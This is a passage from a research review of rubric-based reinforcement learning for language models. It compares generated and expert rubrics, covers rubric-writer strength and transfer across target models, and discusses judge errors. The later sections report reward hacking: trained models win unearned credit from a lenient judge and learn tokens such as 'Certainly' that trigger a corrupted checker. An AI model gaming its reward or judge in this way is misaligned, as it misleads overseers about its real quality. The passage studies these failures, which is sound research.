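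For open-ended tasks, fixed rules have mostly done worse than criteria written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues' generic list of four criteria did worse than prompt-specific rubrics in medicine, and in the last table the four fixed qualities scored lower than checklists on every measure except length-adjusted AlpacaEval. The fixed qualities' apparent improvement on FollowBench is doubtful because the published results for its five difficulty levels average 70.1, not 72.6, and three of the five are identical to another method's.

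Adding a fixed rule to good rubrics has mixed effects. Rezaei and colleagues extended every human-written rubric with a universal criterion from Viswanathan and colleagues, which requires a direct answer in a suitable tone. The win rate fell from 62.2% to 59.1% on everyday prompts and rose from 51.8% to 53.3% on science and maths. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 28.0% to 30.3%, as expected from a rule against off-topic material.

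In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tried to create a reusable rubric with very little expert time. They used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model that rewrites users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria: the rewrite keeps the meaning (0.35), keeps the important names (0.25), is specific (0.25) and is cleanly written (0.15). A judge model scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the reward combined these scores with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

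Although the paper has a financial setting, its training and test questions came from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset. Searching with the original question put an answer in the top three results 71.9% of the time. Training a model to rewrite the question with only the automatic measure as a reward left this rate unchanged, and adding the expert rubric raised it to 74.0%. The paper's headline gain of 6 points is over a model trained on a simple hit-or-miss reward, which scored 68.0%, lower than searching with the original question.

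The two-point gain held across three different weights for the rubric, and two judges not used in training also rated the resulting answers slightly higher. But the rubric added both the experts' criteria and a judge model to the reward. Bansal and colleagues did not test four model-written criteria, so the gain could come simply from having a judge.

### How weak agreement can still train well

Generated rubrics agree only moderately with experts' rubrics, yet models trained on either perform similarly. The best-supported explanation is that a reference answer adds expert knowledge to the generated rubric. On RubricBench, the models whose rubrics fell far behind human ones wrote them from the prompt alone. In Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, adding a reference answer raised the score by 3.9 points, enough to close the gap with physicians' rubrics. This tests the explanation directly,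 though each figure comes from a single reported run. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics may also close some of the gap, since GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2% without reference answers.

Because GRPO uses relative scores, a generated rubric can also miss some of an expert's criteria without changing the training signal. Suppose an expert's rubric has ten equal criteria and the generated one has six of them. Four answers meet five, four, three and two of the six, and none meets any of the other four criteria. Both rubrics then give the same advantages, from +1.34 to −1.34. But if the weakest answer alone meets the four missing criteria, the expert's rubric ranks it top with +1.34, while the generated rubric still gives it −1.34.

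None of these training comparisons measured which of the two cases is more common. RubricBench's selection favours pairs in which a missing requirement decides which answer is better, while 16 answers from one small model probably share many of the same omissions. Tkachenko and colleagues come closest to testing this. On HealthBench, their rubrics' rankings of answers from eight models had a correlation of only 0.39 with the physicians' rankings. They used the rubrics to train a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, and its score on the physicians' criteria for 500 other prompts rose by 20.5%. Training with another set of generated rubrics, which had a correlation of 0.37, led to a score about 0.03 lower on a scale where 1 is full marks, and the margin of error for that difference excludes zero. They did not train a copy of the model on the physicians' rubrics, so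 the effect of the remaining disagreement on the score is unknown.

Moderate agreement may be enough because training averages over many prompts. If a rubric writer omits the dose from one rubric and a warning sign from another, the errors push the target model in different directions and partly cancel. Recurring errors, such as rewarding compliance with harmful requests in some RubricBench rubrics, don't cancel this way. HealthBench would show little of the resulting damage.

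The tests could also hide a difference between generated and human-written rubrics, since most of them score answers with rubrics and a judge model. A target model that learns to write answers in a style that suits rubrics will score well whoever wrote the rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' and Ding and colleagues' experiments, the same judge also gave the training rewards, so any habit it favours raises both the rewards and the test scores. Rezaei and colleagues' results allow a partial check. If rubric scores hid the weakness of generated criteria, the generated rubrics should do relatively worse on win rates. On everyday prompts they produced 61% of the human rubrics' improvement by rubric score and 59% by win rate, and in science and maths they produced 63% and 73%. The rubric scores don't seem to have hidden much in these experiments. But a model also decided the win rates, and none of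 the projects that trained on both generated and human-written rubrics asked people which model's answers they preferred.

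## How much the strength of the rubric-writing model matters

Most comparisons of rubric writers also change something else, such as the prompts or the material the writer reads. Gunjal and colleagues changed only the writer in one experiment. They had six models write rubrics for about 4,000 HealthBench prompts without seeing reference answers, then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each set of rubrics. The table shows how the copies scored on 1,000 other prompts. The first row repeats the earlier result for rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers.

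| Rubric writer | Saw reference answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.7% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | No | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | No | 32.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | No | 31.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | No | 31.1% |

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that larger or more capable models generally write more effective rubrics. Among the writers without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score, which fits this conclusion, but the rest of the ranking doesn't. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked above the 32-billion one, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, ranked slightly below GPT-4o-mini. The best and worst of these writers were 3.1 points apart, while showing o3-mini the reference answers added 3.5 points. Using a rubric at all made a bigger difference,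 since even the weakest writer's rubrics led to a score 7.2 points higher than plain ratings did.

The paper gives only one score per writer. Its two runs of what appears to be the same full-rubric recipe differ by 1.3 points, which suggests random variation of about a point. With a standard deviation of one point, the best and worst of six equally good writers would typically score about 2.5 points apart. GPT-4o's lead could be real, but the order of the other five means little. The benefit of reference answers is less likely to be chance, because it isn't a gap between the best and worst of six. All six writers date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

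"Strength" also covers several abilities. A rubric writer needs general capability to work out what a prompt demands and turn it into criteria a judge can check. It needs domain knowledge to supply the right dose for a feverish two-year-old. It also needs to judge what people care about, because a writer with the first two abilities can still reward a long explanation when the parent mainly needs to know when to go to hospital. HealthBench requires all three, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The reference answers mainly add domain knowledge, though they also show what physicians consider worth mentioning.

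### Newer models on RubricBench

Doing well on RubricBench depends more on knowing what people care about, because many of its human rubrics contain requirements that the prompt doesn't state. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on it, having each one both write rubrics and judge answers. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that people preferred.

| Model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human over own |
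|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

Models judged less accurately with their own rubrics than with human rubrics, and this gap narrowed by less than five points between GPT-4o-mini (2024) and Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025). Accuracy with the model's own rubrics rose by 13.7 points, but much of the rise probably came from better judging. Gemini 3 Pro was also 9.1 points ahead with the human rubrics, where only the judging differed. Its gap is the smallest partly because it did worse with the human rubrics than Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model.

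Zhang and colleagues also let models use more computation on the rubrics. Sampling 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Extra rounds of refinement took GPT-4o-mini from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini 3 Flash from 58.0% to 58.2%. Adding human criteria worked much better. Increasing their number from two, chosen at random, to as many as eight raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 8.2 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 9.9. With only two, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.5%, better than Gemini 3 Pro with a complete rubric of its own.

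GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, did no better than Gemini 3 Pro. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-5.4's accuracy at 60.3% with its own rubrics and 61.1% without rubrics.

There is some evidence that newer rubric-writing models help. In *From Cases to Criteria*, Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) kept the judge fixed and compared three versions of a Qwen model as rubric writers on 230 RubricBench pairs. They also tested each version inside RubricDuo, a system that shows the rubric writer human rubrics for other prompts.

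| Rubric writer | Prompt only | With RubricDuo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-flash | 45.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.7-flash | 47.1 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 54.9 | 55.9 |

The judge scored 47.0% with no rubric. Rubrics from the two older models did not improve that score on their own, while rubrics from the newest model added eight points. The newest model's rubrics recovered 53% of the human criteria, compared with 34% and 40% for the older two. Human rubrics did far better, at 75.1%. With only 230 pairs, each of these figures could be off by several points.

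RubricDuo searches 917 human-written rubrics for criteria that check the same kind of requirement as the new task, even if they cover another topic. In the paper's example, a user wants a hotel for two nights for at most $300, including fees. The system can draw on a restaurant-booking rubric that requires the total to include a service charge. With the retrieved criteria, the oldest rubric-writing model matched the newest one without them, while the newest gained only one point.

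### Learning from preference labels

Sun and colleagues came much closer to human rubrics by using preference data. They took pairs of answers from a set of about 36,600 human-ranked pairs and asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for criteria that separate the preferred answer from the other. Over three rounds, they focused on pairs that the existing criteria ranked incorrectly or correctly by only a narrow margin. They also trained a small network to select criteria for each prompt, and the training set each criterion's weight.

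GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench with six criteria per prompt from this collection, compared with 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 80.3% as the judge with the same collection. Most of the gain depended on the learned weights, since accuracy fell to 64.3% when the researchers weighted the six criteria equally. For these pairs, knowing what matters most to people improved accuracy far more than using a larger or newer model to write the rubrics.

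The result may overstate the method's value. The ranked pairs come from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the criteria could still reflect preferences particular to that dataset. On three broader preference tests, the learned criteria averaged 87.2%, almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B's 87.0% without a rubric. The researchers also didn't train a target model on the resulting scores.

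*C2* uses preference labels to improve a much smaller writer. It starts with 5,000 pairs of answers with known preferences. For each pair, an eight-billion-parameter model writes 16 rubrics after reading the prompt and both answers. The same model then judges the pair without a rubric and with each of the 16. The effect of a rubric is the change in

margin = log(probability of choosing the preferred answer) − log(probability of choosing the other)

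A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the margin positive and higher than it was without a rubric, and as misleading if it makes the margin negative and lower. Suppose the judge has a 60% chance of choosing the preferred answer on its own, which is a margin of about 0.4. A rubric that raises the chance to 80% (a margin of 1.4) is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% (−0.8) is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the margin falls but stays positive.

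The writer then trains with DPO on the most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair. The judge trains with GRPO and is rewarded for choosing the preferred answer and for labelling the rubric correctly, so that it can later ignore misleading rubrics.

The table shows average accuracy on four preference tests for two judges, Qwen3-8B and the weaker Tulu3-8B. The judges in the first three rows were trained on preference labels but not trained to reject rubrics.

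| Source of the rubric | Qwen3-8B | Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 74.7 | 55.0 |
| The same model, with no training as a writer | 75.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 70.4 |
| *C2*'s trained writer and judge | 78.5 | 58.3 |

Training made up for the advantage of a rubric writer four times as large for Qwen3-8B, but closed only about a fifth of the gap for Tulu3-8B. One reason a larger writer helps may be that the writer sees both answers. A capable writer can work out which is better and choose criteria that lead a weak judge to pick it. Rubrics for training a target model usually have to be written before the model answers, so a large writer's advantage could be smaller there.

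Better rubrics explain only part of the Qwen result, because *C2*'s judge could also reject bad ones. On three of the tests, using an untrained rubric writer lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.5 points, and using a judge that couldn't reject rubrics lowered it by 2.3. Rejecting rubrics matters most when they are poor. When nine in ten rubrics were low-quality, *C2* judged 70% of a set of difficult pairs correctly, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge.

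When GPT-5 rated the rubrics directly on a scale from 1 to 5, training also raised Qwen3-8B's average from 3.15 to 3.52, close to Qwen3-32B's 3.62. Training on preference labels can therefore partly make up for a writer's smaller size, at least among these models from 2024 and 2025. Target models trained on *C2*'s choices also did better than those trained on choices made without rubrics, but the project did not train target models on choices made with the larger model's rubrics.

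### Specialist questions and unsupported claims

Domain knowledge matters more when the prompts come from specialist fields. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used 700 prompts in healthcare, finance, law and research, and compared how generated and expert rubrics ranked eight answers to each. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.21 for Qwen3-8B, 0.28 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.43 for GPT-5.2. Model size predicted the correlation poorly, since a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters reached only 0.29. The models with higher correlations also wrote longer rubrics, which tend to produce fewer ties, so the correlations don't measure domain knowledge alone.

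The researchers then trained rubric writers with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which reached 0.43, 0.45 and 0.46. These models first imitated about 207,000 generated rubrics, mostly from Li and colleagues' dataset, which leading models such as GPT-5.1 had helped write. Reinforcement learning, which needed no preference labels, then rewarded a rubric if an answer written to satisfy it also scored well on other rubrics for the same prompt. The small writers matched GPT-5.2, but some of their knowledge came from larger models, and their rubrics were nearly twice as long as GPT-5.2's. *Writer-R1* (2026) reports a similar result for open-ended writing, where a 4-billion-parameter model that had imitated 19,000 rubrics from Qwen3-32B guided revisions about as well as human-curated criteria.

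More capable models seem to write better rubrics for prompts that demand a conclusion the evidence can't support. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such tasks. An answer with unsupported claims could score at least as well as an honest one on 8% to 15% of tasks when the leading models wrote the rubrics, 17% to 18% when a middle group did, and 26% when the small GPT-5.4-mini did.

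These rates depend heavily on how the researchers measured them. On 45 of the hardest tasks, changing only the model that checked for unsupported claims raised one writer's rate from 33% to 76%. The quality of a writer's rubrics also varies a lot by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, and on 27 of those tasks, some rubrics failed and others held up. A developer who generates one rubric per prompt may therefore get a poor one even from a strong writer.

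The usual measures of agreement often show little difference between recent models as rubric writers. *RUBAS* (2026) found that, on 200 tasks about the safety of AI agents, rubrics from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen model produced broadly similar scores, while rubrics revised by people were stricter. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026) compared Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the small Qwen3.8-27B on 105 HealthBench prompts, and also found few significant differences in how well their rubrics agreed with physicians' rubrics.

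A test closer to training did find a difference between the rubric writers. Skalnes and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its own answers to meet every criterion in a generated rubric, then counted how many more of the physicians' criteria the answers met. With Opus 5's rubrics, the edited answers gained 11% of the physician criteria that the originals had missed. With the other two writers' rubrics, the gain was not clearly above zero. Even with the best writer, satisfying the whole rubric left about nine in ten of the missed criteria unmet, though the researchers asked for minimal edits and training could change the answers more. Earlier studies were less likely to reveal this problem because, as Tkachenko and colleagues point out, they mostly tested rubrics on answers from models no stronger than the rubric writer.

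## Whether the same rubrics work for different target models

Good rubrics take many model calls or hours of expert time to write, so a developer with a new target model would like to reuse earlier work. One option is to train the new model on an existing set of rubrics, though the criteria may be based on the answers of another model that makes different mistakes. Another is to use a trained rubric writer to generate new rubrics for a model it has not been used with before. Most of the evidence is about using existing rubrics on models of different sizes.

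### One set of rubrics, three models

In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a rubric from the prompt, then tests it by writing a bad answer that meets every criterion. In the paper's simplest example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a separate check, made without seeing the rubric, confirms that the flaw is serious, the model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer passes. This cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

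In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) build a rubric one criterion at a time and test each candidate on two pairs of answers. For one pair, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it doesn't. For the other, it writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, then edits it to comply. The criterion stays only if the complying answer is better in both pairs. For example, on the question of which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, the criterion "check the options in at least two separate steps" fails because a one-step explanation is just as good.

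Both projects trained the same three Qwen models with GRPO on prompts from WildChat. GPT-4.1-mini judged answers during training, and GPT-4.1 judged them in the tests. The table shows gains over the starting model, in percentage points, on length-adjusted AlpacaEval and style-adjusted Arena-Hard. ChasingTail is an earlier method that refines criteria by contrasting strong answers.

| Project and test | Source of the rubrics | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
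|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Armor*, AlpacaEval | One request | +2.6 | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| | ChasingTail | +7.2 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| | RubricArmor | +8.7 | +4.7 | +2.5 |
| *Rubric Armor*, Arena-Hard | One request | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| | ChasingTail | +1.8 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| | RubricArmor | +2.7 | +3.1 | +3.6 |
| *Rubrics on Trial*, AlpacaEval | One request | +2.1 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| | ChasingTail | +2.7 | +6.7 | +3.5 |
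| | Rubrics on Trial | +3.9 | +9.5 | +3.8 |
| *Rubrics on Trial*, Arena-Hard | One request | +1.9 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| | ChasingTail | +4.3 | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| | Rubrics on Trial | +5.5 | +4.5 | +2.7 |

These three sources rank in the same order for every target model, on both tests and in both projects. The ranks of two simpler checklist methods, TICK and RocketEval, vary more between target models. In *Rubric Armor*'s AlpacaEval results, TICK ranked last of five for both Qwen2.5 models but second for Qwen3-4B, while RocketEval ranked second for Qwen2.5-7B and last for Qwen3-4B.

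Many of the individual leads could be due to chance. Each new method led its closest rival by only 0.1 to 2.8 points, and the two papers' scores for the same starting models differ by up to 1.1 points on these tests. The consistency across models is more convincing, because if five methods were equally good, a given one would score highest for all three models on a test about 1 time in 125.

The size of the gain doesn't seem to depend consistently on the target model. ChasingTail's AlpacaEval gain was larger for the 3-billion-parameter model in one project and for the 7-billion-parameter model in the other. The projects used different models to write the rubrics, so the reversal could be due to that difference or to chance.

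RubricArmor's rubrics also helped outside general chat. On HealthBench Hard, they raised the three models' average scores by 2.0, 3.3 and 2.7 points, compared with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7 for rubrics generated in a single request. The two projects share several researchers, so they are not independent. The training and test judges also come from the same family and may share preferences.

*Writer-R1* provides some evidence from human readers that the same rubrics can work for models of different sizes. It trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on one collection of writing rubrics, and four experts rated anonymised answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised the smaller model's average from 0.546 to 0.708 and the larger one's from 0.592 to 0.741. Much of this gain probably came from imitating answers by a 32-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning began. On WritingBench, reinforcement learning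 accounted for only 0.047 of the smaller model's total gain of 0.182. On another writing test, training made the smaller model worse at summarising and the larger one slightly worse at dialogue.

### Failures at different sizes

Reward hacking also occurs across model sizes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same medical rubrics, using the error-prone GPT-4o-mini as judge. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of this judge's newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected. The share began near 39% at every size and rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

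Larger models still wrote better answers according to the reference score, which comes from stronger judges not used in training. That score peaked around the middle of the run for the two smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter model scored highest at its last checkpoint, so its quality showed no lasting decline even though its unearned credit grew. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each size only once.

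*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in smaller Qwen3 models, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the reference scores, on HealthBench Hard for medicine and on a set of research questions for science. The table shows results for ordinary training on full rubrics. All figures except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600.

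| Subject and model size | Training score | Peak reference score | Late reference score | Criteria credited only by the training judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 97.2 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 57.6% |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 96.9 | 27.9 | 23.2 | 47.1% |
| Medicine, 8 billion | 98.0 | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 92.7 | 50.3 | 34.4 | 48.3% |
| Science, 4 billion | 96.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.7% |
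| Science, 8 billion | 94.8 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |

Every model's reference score fell after its peak. The largest model lost the smallest share of its peak score, about 10% in medicine and 25% in science, while the smaller models lost 17% to 18% in medicine and 32% to 34% in science. Unearned credit was also more common in the smaller models, probably because they meet fewer criteria, which gives a lenient judge more chances to award credit by mistake. Almost none of this is visible in the training scores, which in medicine differ by about one point across models whose late reference scores range from 16 to 28.

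The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, but the share left out has to be tuned for each model. In medicine, dropping about half the criteria worked best for the two larger models but didn't help the smallest, which did better with about 30% dropped. In science, dropping 30% worked best for the middle-sized model, and dropping half worked best for the other two. A developer who reuses the rubrics for another model may therefore still have to search again for good training settings.

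### Criteria drawn from other models' answers

The checklists in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* came from the failures of small Qwen2.5 models. Viswanathan and colleagues trained both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base version, which had no instruction training. The table shows the change in points for both models and for a copy of the base model trained to imitate WildChat answers instead.

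| Test | Instruct model, checklists | Base model, checklists | Base model, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +1.3 | +7.5 | +4.4 |
| InFoBench | +6.0 | +5.7 | +4.7 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | +3.9 | +12.9 | +17.0 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | +5.6 | −2.5 | −15.3 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | +0.9 | +1.1 | −1.9 |

The checklists also improved the base model on all three instruction-following tests. It gained more than the instruct model on two of them, probably because it had more room to improve. On Arena-Hard, the instruct model improved but the base model got worse. Viswanathan and colleagues did not train models from other families.

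Criteria can also come from answers by models much stronger than the target. RubricArmor got its flawed answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and *Rubrics on Trial* got its test answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both sets of rubrics still improved Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which presumably make cruder mistakes than the models that wrote the answers.

A mathematical result in *Rubrics on Trial* helps explain when this could go wrong. Suppose training makes a model meet every criterion while otherwise changing it as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. The trained model then produces the answers that the starting model would have given, restricted to those that meet the rubric. For a prompt x,

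quality after training = average quality of the starting model's answers to x that meet the rubric

This average depends on the starting model, so a rubric that helps one model can harm another. For example, suppose a criterion requires answers to the fever question to state a dose, and that a correct dose is worth 1, a wrong dose 0, and advice to follow the packet 0.5. If a strong model gets the dose right 95% of the time, the criterion raises its average from 0.5 to 0.95. If a weak model gets it right 40% of the time, the criterion lowers its average from 0.5 to 0.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers might support keeping the criterion, and a small target model would then learn to state wrong doses confidently. Requiring the correct dose would remove this particular problem.

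### A trained writer with new models

*Writer-R1* also tests whether a rubric writer can help models it has not worked with. Each of six target models wrote a draft, received an assessment based on a rubric, and revised it up to four times. Only the source of the rubric changed. The table shows WritingBench scores for three of the targets, with their ordinary scores for comparison.

| Source of the rubric | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
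|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| People | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.838 |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.809 | 0.845 | 0.843 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.849 |

No source of rubrics was best for every target model. RubricGen-4B, the project's small model trained to write rubrics, matched the human rubrics for DeepSeek-V3, beat them for V3.1, and reached 0.864 for V3.2-Exp, the highest score among these sources. Human rubrics worked best for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Part of the improvement over no feedback may come from having several attempts, since the procedure can return the best of five drafts.

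These results cover more model families than the training experiments do, but the target models' parameters never changed. A model that reads criticism of its draft can ignore a bad criterion, but in reinforcement learning that criterion would keep affecting the reward.

### Why a rubric stops separating answers

GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If a target model meets a criterion with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that a group of n answers all get the same verdict is

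pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

In those groups, the criterion does not affect which answers training encourages. The pass rate has a large effect for groups of eight, the size used in *Rubric Armor* and *Writer-R1*.

| How often the model meets the criterion | Groups in which the criterion separates answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 2% or 98% | 15% |

A criterion that divides a small model's answers evenly may provide little training signal for a much stronger model that nearly always meets it. Hard criteria also provide little signal for a weak model that almost never meets them.

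Judging errors also matter more when the answers all deserve the same score. If eight answers meet every criterion but the judge wrongly rejects one criterion in one answer, GRPO's scaling gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, however small that criterion's weight. Training then makes the model less likely to produce a good answer.

The revision experiment in *Writer-R1* gives an idea of how much room for improvement one generator's rubrics can leave different models. A draft needed 90% of the available points to avoid further revision. With RubricGen-4B's rubrics, the six target models averaged between 0.68 and 2.45 revisions per prompt, so at least 32% of the lowest-averaging model's first drafts must have passed. In training, *Writer-R1* draws a new group of responses up to three times when all eight scores are equal, which helps if the tie was due to chance but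 not if the model almost always meets every criterion.

All the target models trained in these studies are Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning produced large gains even from spurious rewards, so a gain shared by several Qwen models is weak evidence that the content of the rubrics mattered. The consistent differences between rubric methods are better evidence. Many existing criteria may be too easy for leading models, and none of these studies trained one.

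A developer can check for this before training by sampling answers from the new target model and counting the criteria that receive mixed verdicts. With 100 prompts and eight answers each, the check requires judging 800 answers, compared with about 48,000 for each training run in *Rubric Armor*.

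## When the judge gives credit that was not earned

Training can make a judge's mistakes more frequent. If the answers the judge overrates share something the model can reproduce, such as a stock phrase, the model will learn to write more answers like them, and the judge will overrate those too.

Mistakes without a pattern do less harm. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share a of the answers that fail a criterion, and wrongly rejects a share b of the answers that meet it, purely at random. On average, an answer that fails gets a and an answer that passes gets 1 − b, so the lead of a good answer over a bad one is

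1 − a − b

instead of 1. With a at 30% and b at 10%, the lead is still 0.6, so training goes in the right direction but more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of noisy rewards, uses this quantity, which statisticians call Youden's index. The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gave random wrong verdicts to a model that was learning to write code. Its best test score was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where the verdict is a coin toss.

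Mistakes that follow a pattern can be far worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add decimal numbers, a task where a program can compute the right answer, and corrupted the checker in controlled ways. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word. Its arithmetic stayed mostly correct but stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like code and finish with an arbitrary number. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another run, the checker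 accepted answers that were nearly right, and by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model wrote.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a judge makes an error matters less than whether the model being trained can learn to trigger it. They also report that model judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers, and that their error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. One judge in their review correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform in training.

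### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much unearned credit builds up when rewards come from generated rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from Li and colleagues' dataset. For each subject, they trained one copy using rewards from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another using rewards from a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with the same training settings. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the reference score by applying the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between the training score and the reference score comes from the judging.

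The researchers chose the two judges by comparing several candidates' verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority verdict. The table shows mistakes as a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine, wrongly credited | Medicine, wrongly refused | Science, wrongly credited | Science, wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
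| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All five judges made more mistakes in the answer's favour than against it. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical verdicts. Yet if the panel accepted only 30 out of 100 criteria, a judge with GPT-4o-mini's error rates would credit about 23 of those 30 and another 10 that the panel rejected. Nearly a third of its credit would be unearned before training began.

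To isolate what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues count only newly credited criteria, which the training judge accepts at one checkpoint but rejected 25 steps earlier. They define

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge starts to credit the model's answer to the fever question with meeting three criteria: basing the dose on body weight (weight 5), warning against aspirin (3) and naming the signs that call for urgent care (2). All three panel models accept the dose criterion but reject the urgent-care criterion, because the answer only says to see a doctor if worried. They disagree about the aspirin warning. The exploitation rate is 2/10, or 20%, because the measure leaves out disputed criteria. Counting the aspirin warning as unearned too would raise the rate to 50%.

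| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no panel member considered met. The starting rates are weak evidence that the model had learned to exploit the judge, because inconsistent judging between checkpoints also produces new credit. The rise from those rates is better evidence, but part of it may have occurred because the model had already met the easy criteria, leaving only harder ones for new credit.

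Training with the weak judge still improved the model. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of the run, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. The training score kept rising, so a developer watching only that score would not have known that training had stopped helping.

HealthBench provides a check with different rubrics, written by physicians, and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The table shows the two medical runs' scores on 1,000 prompts.

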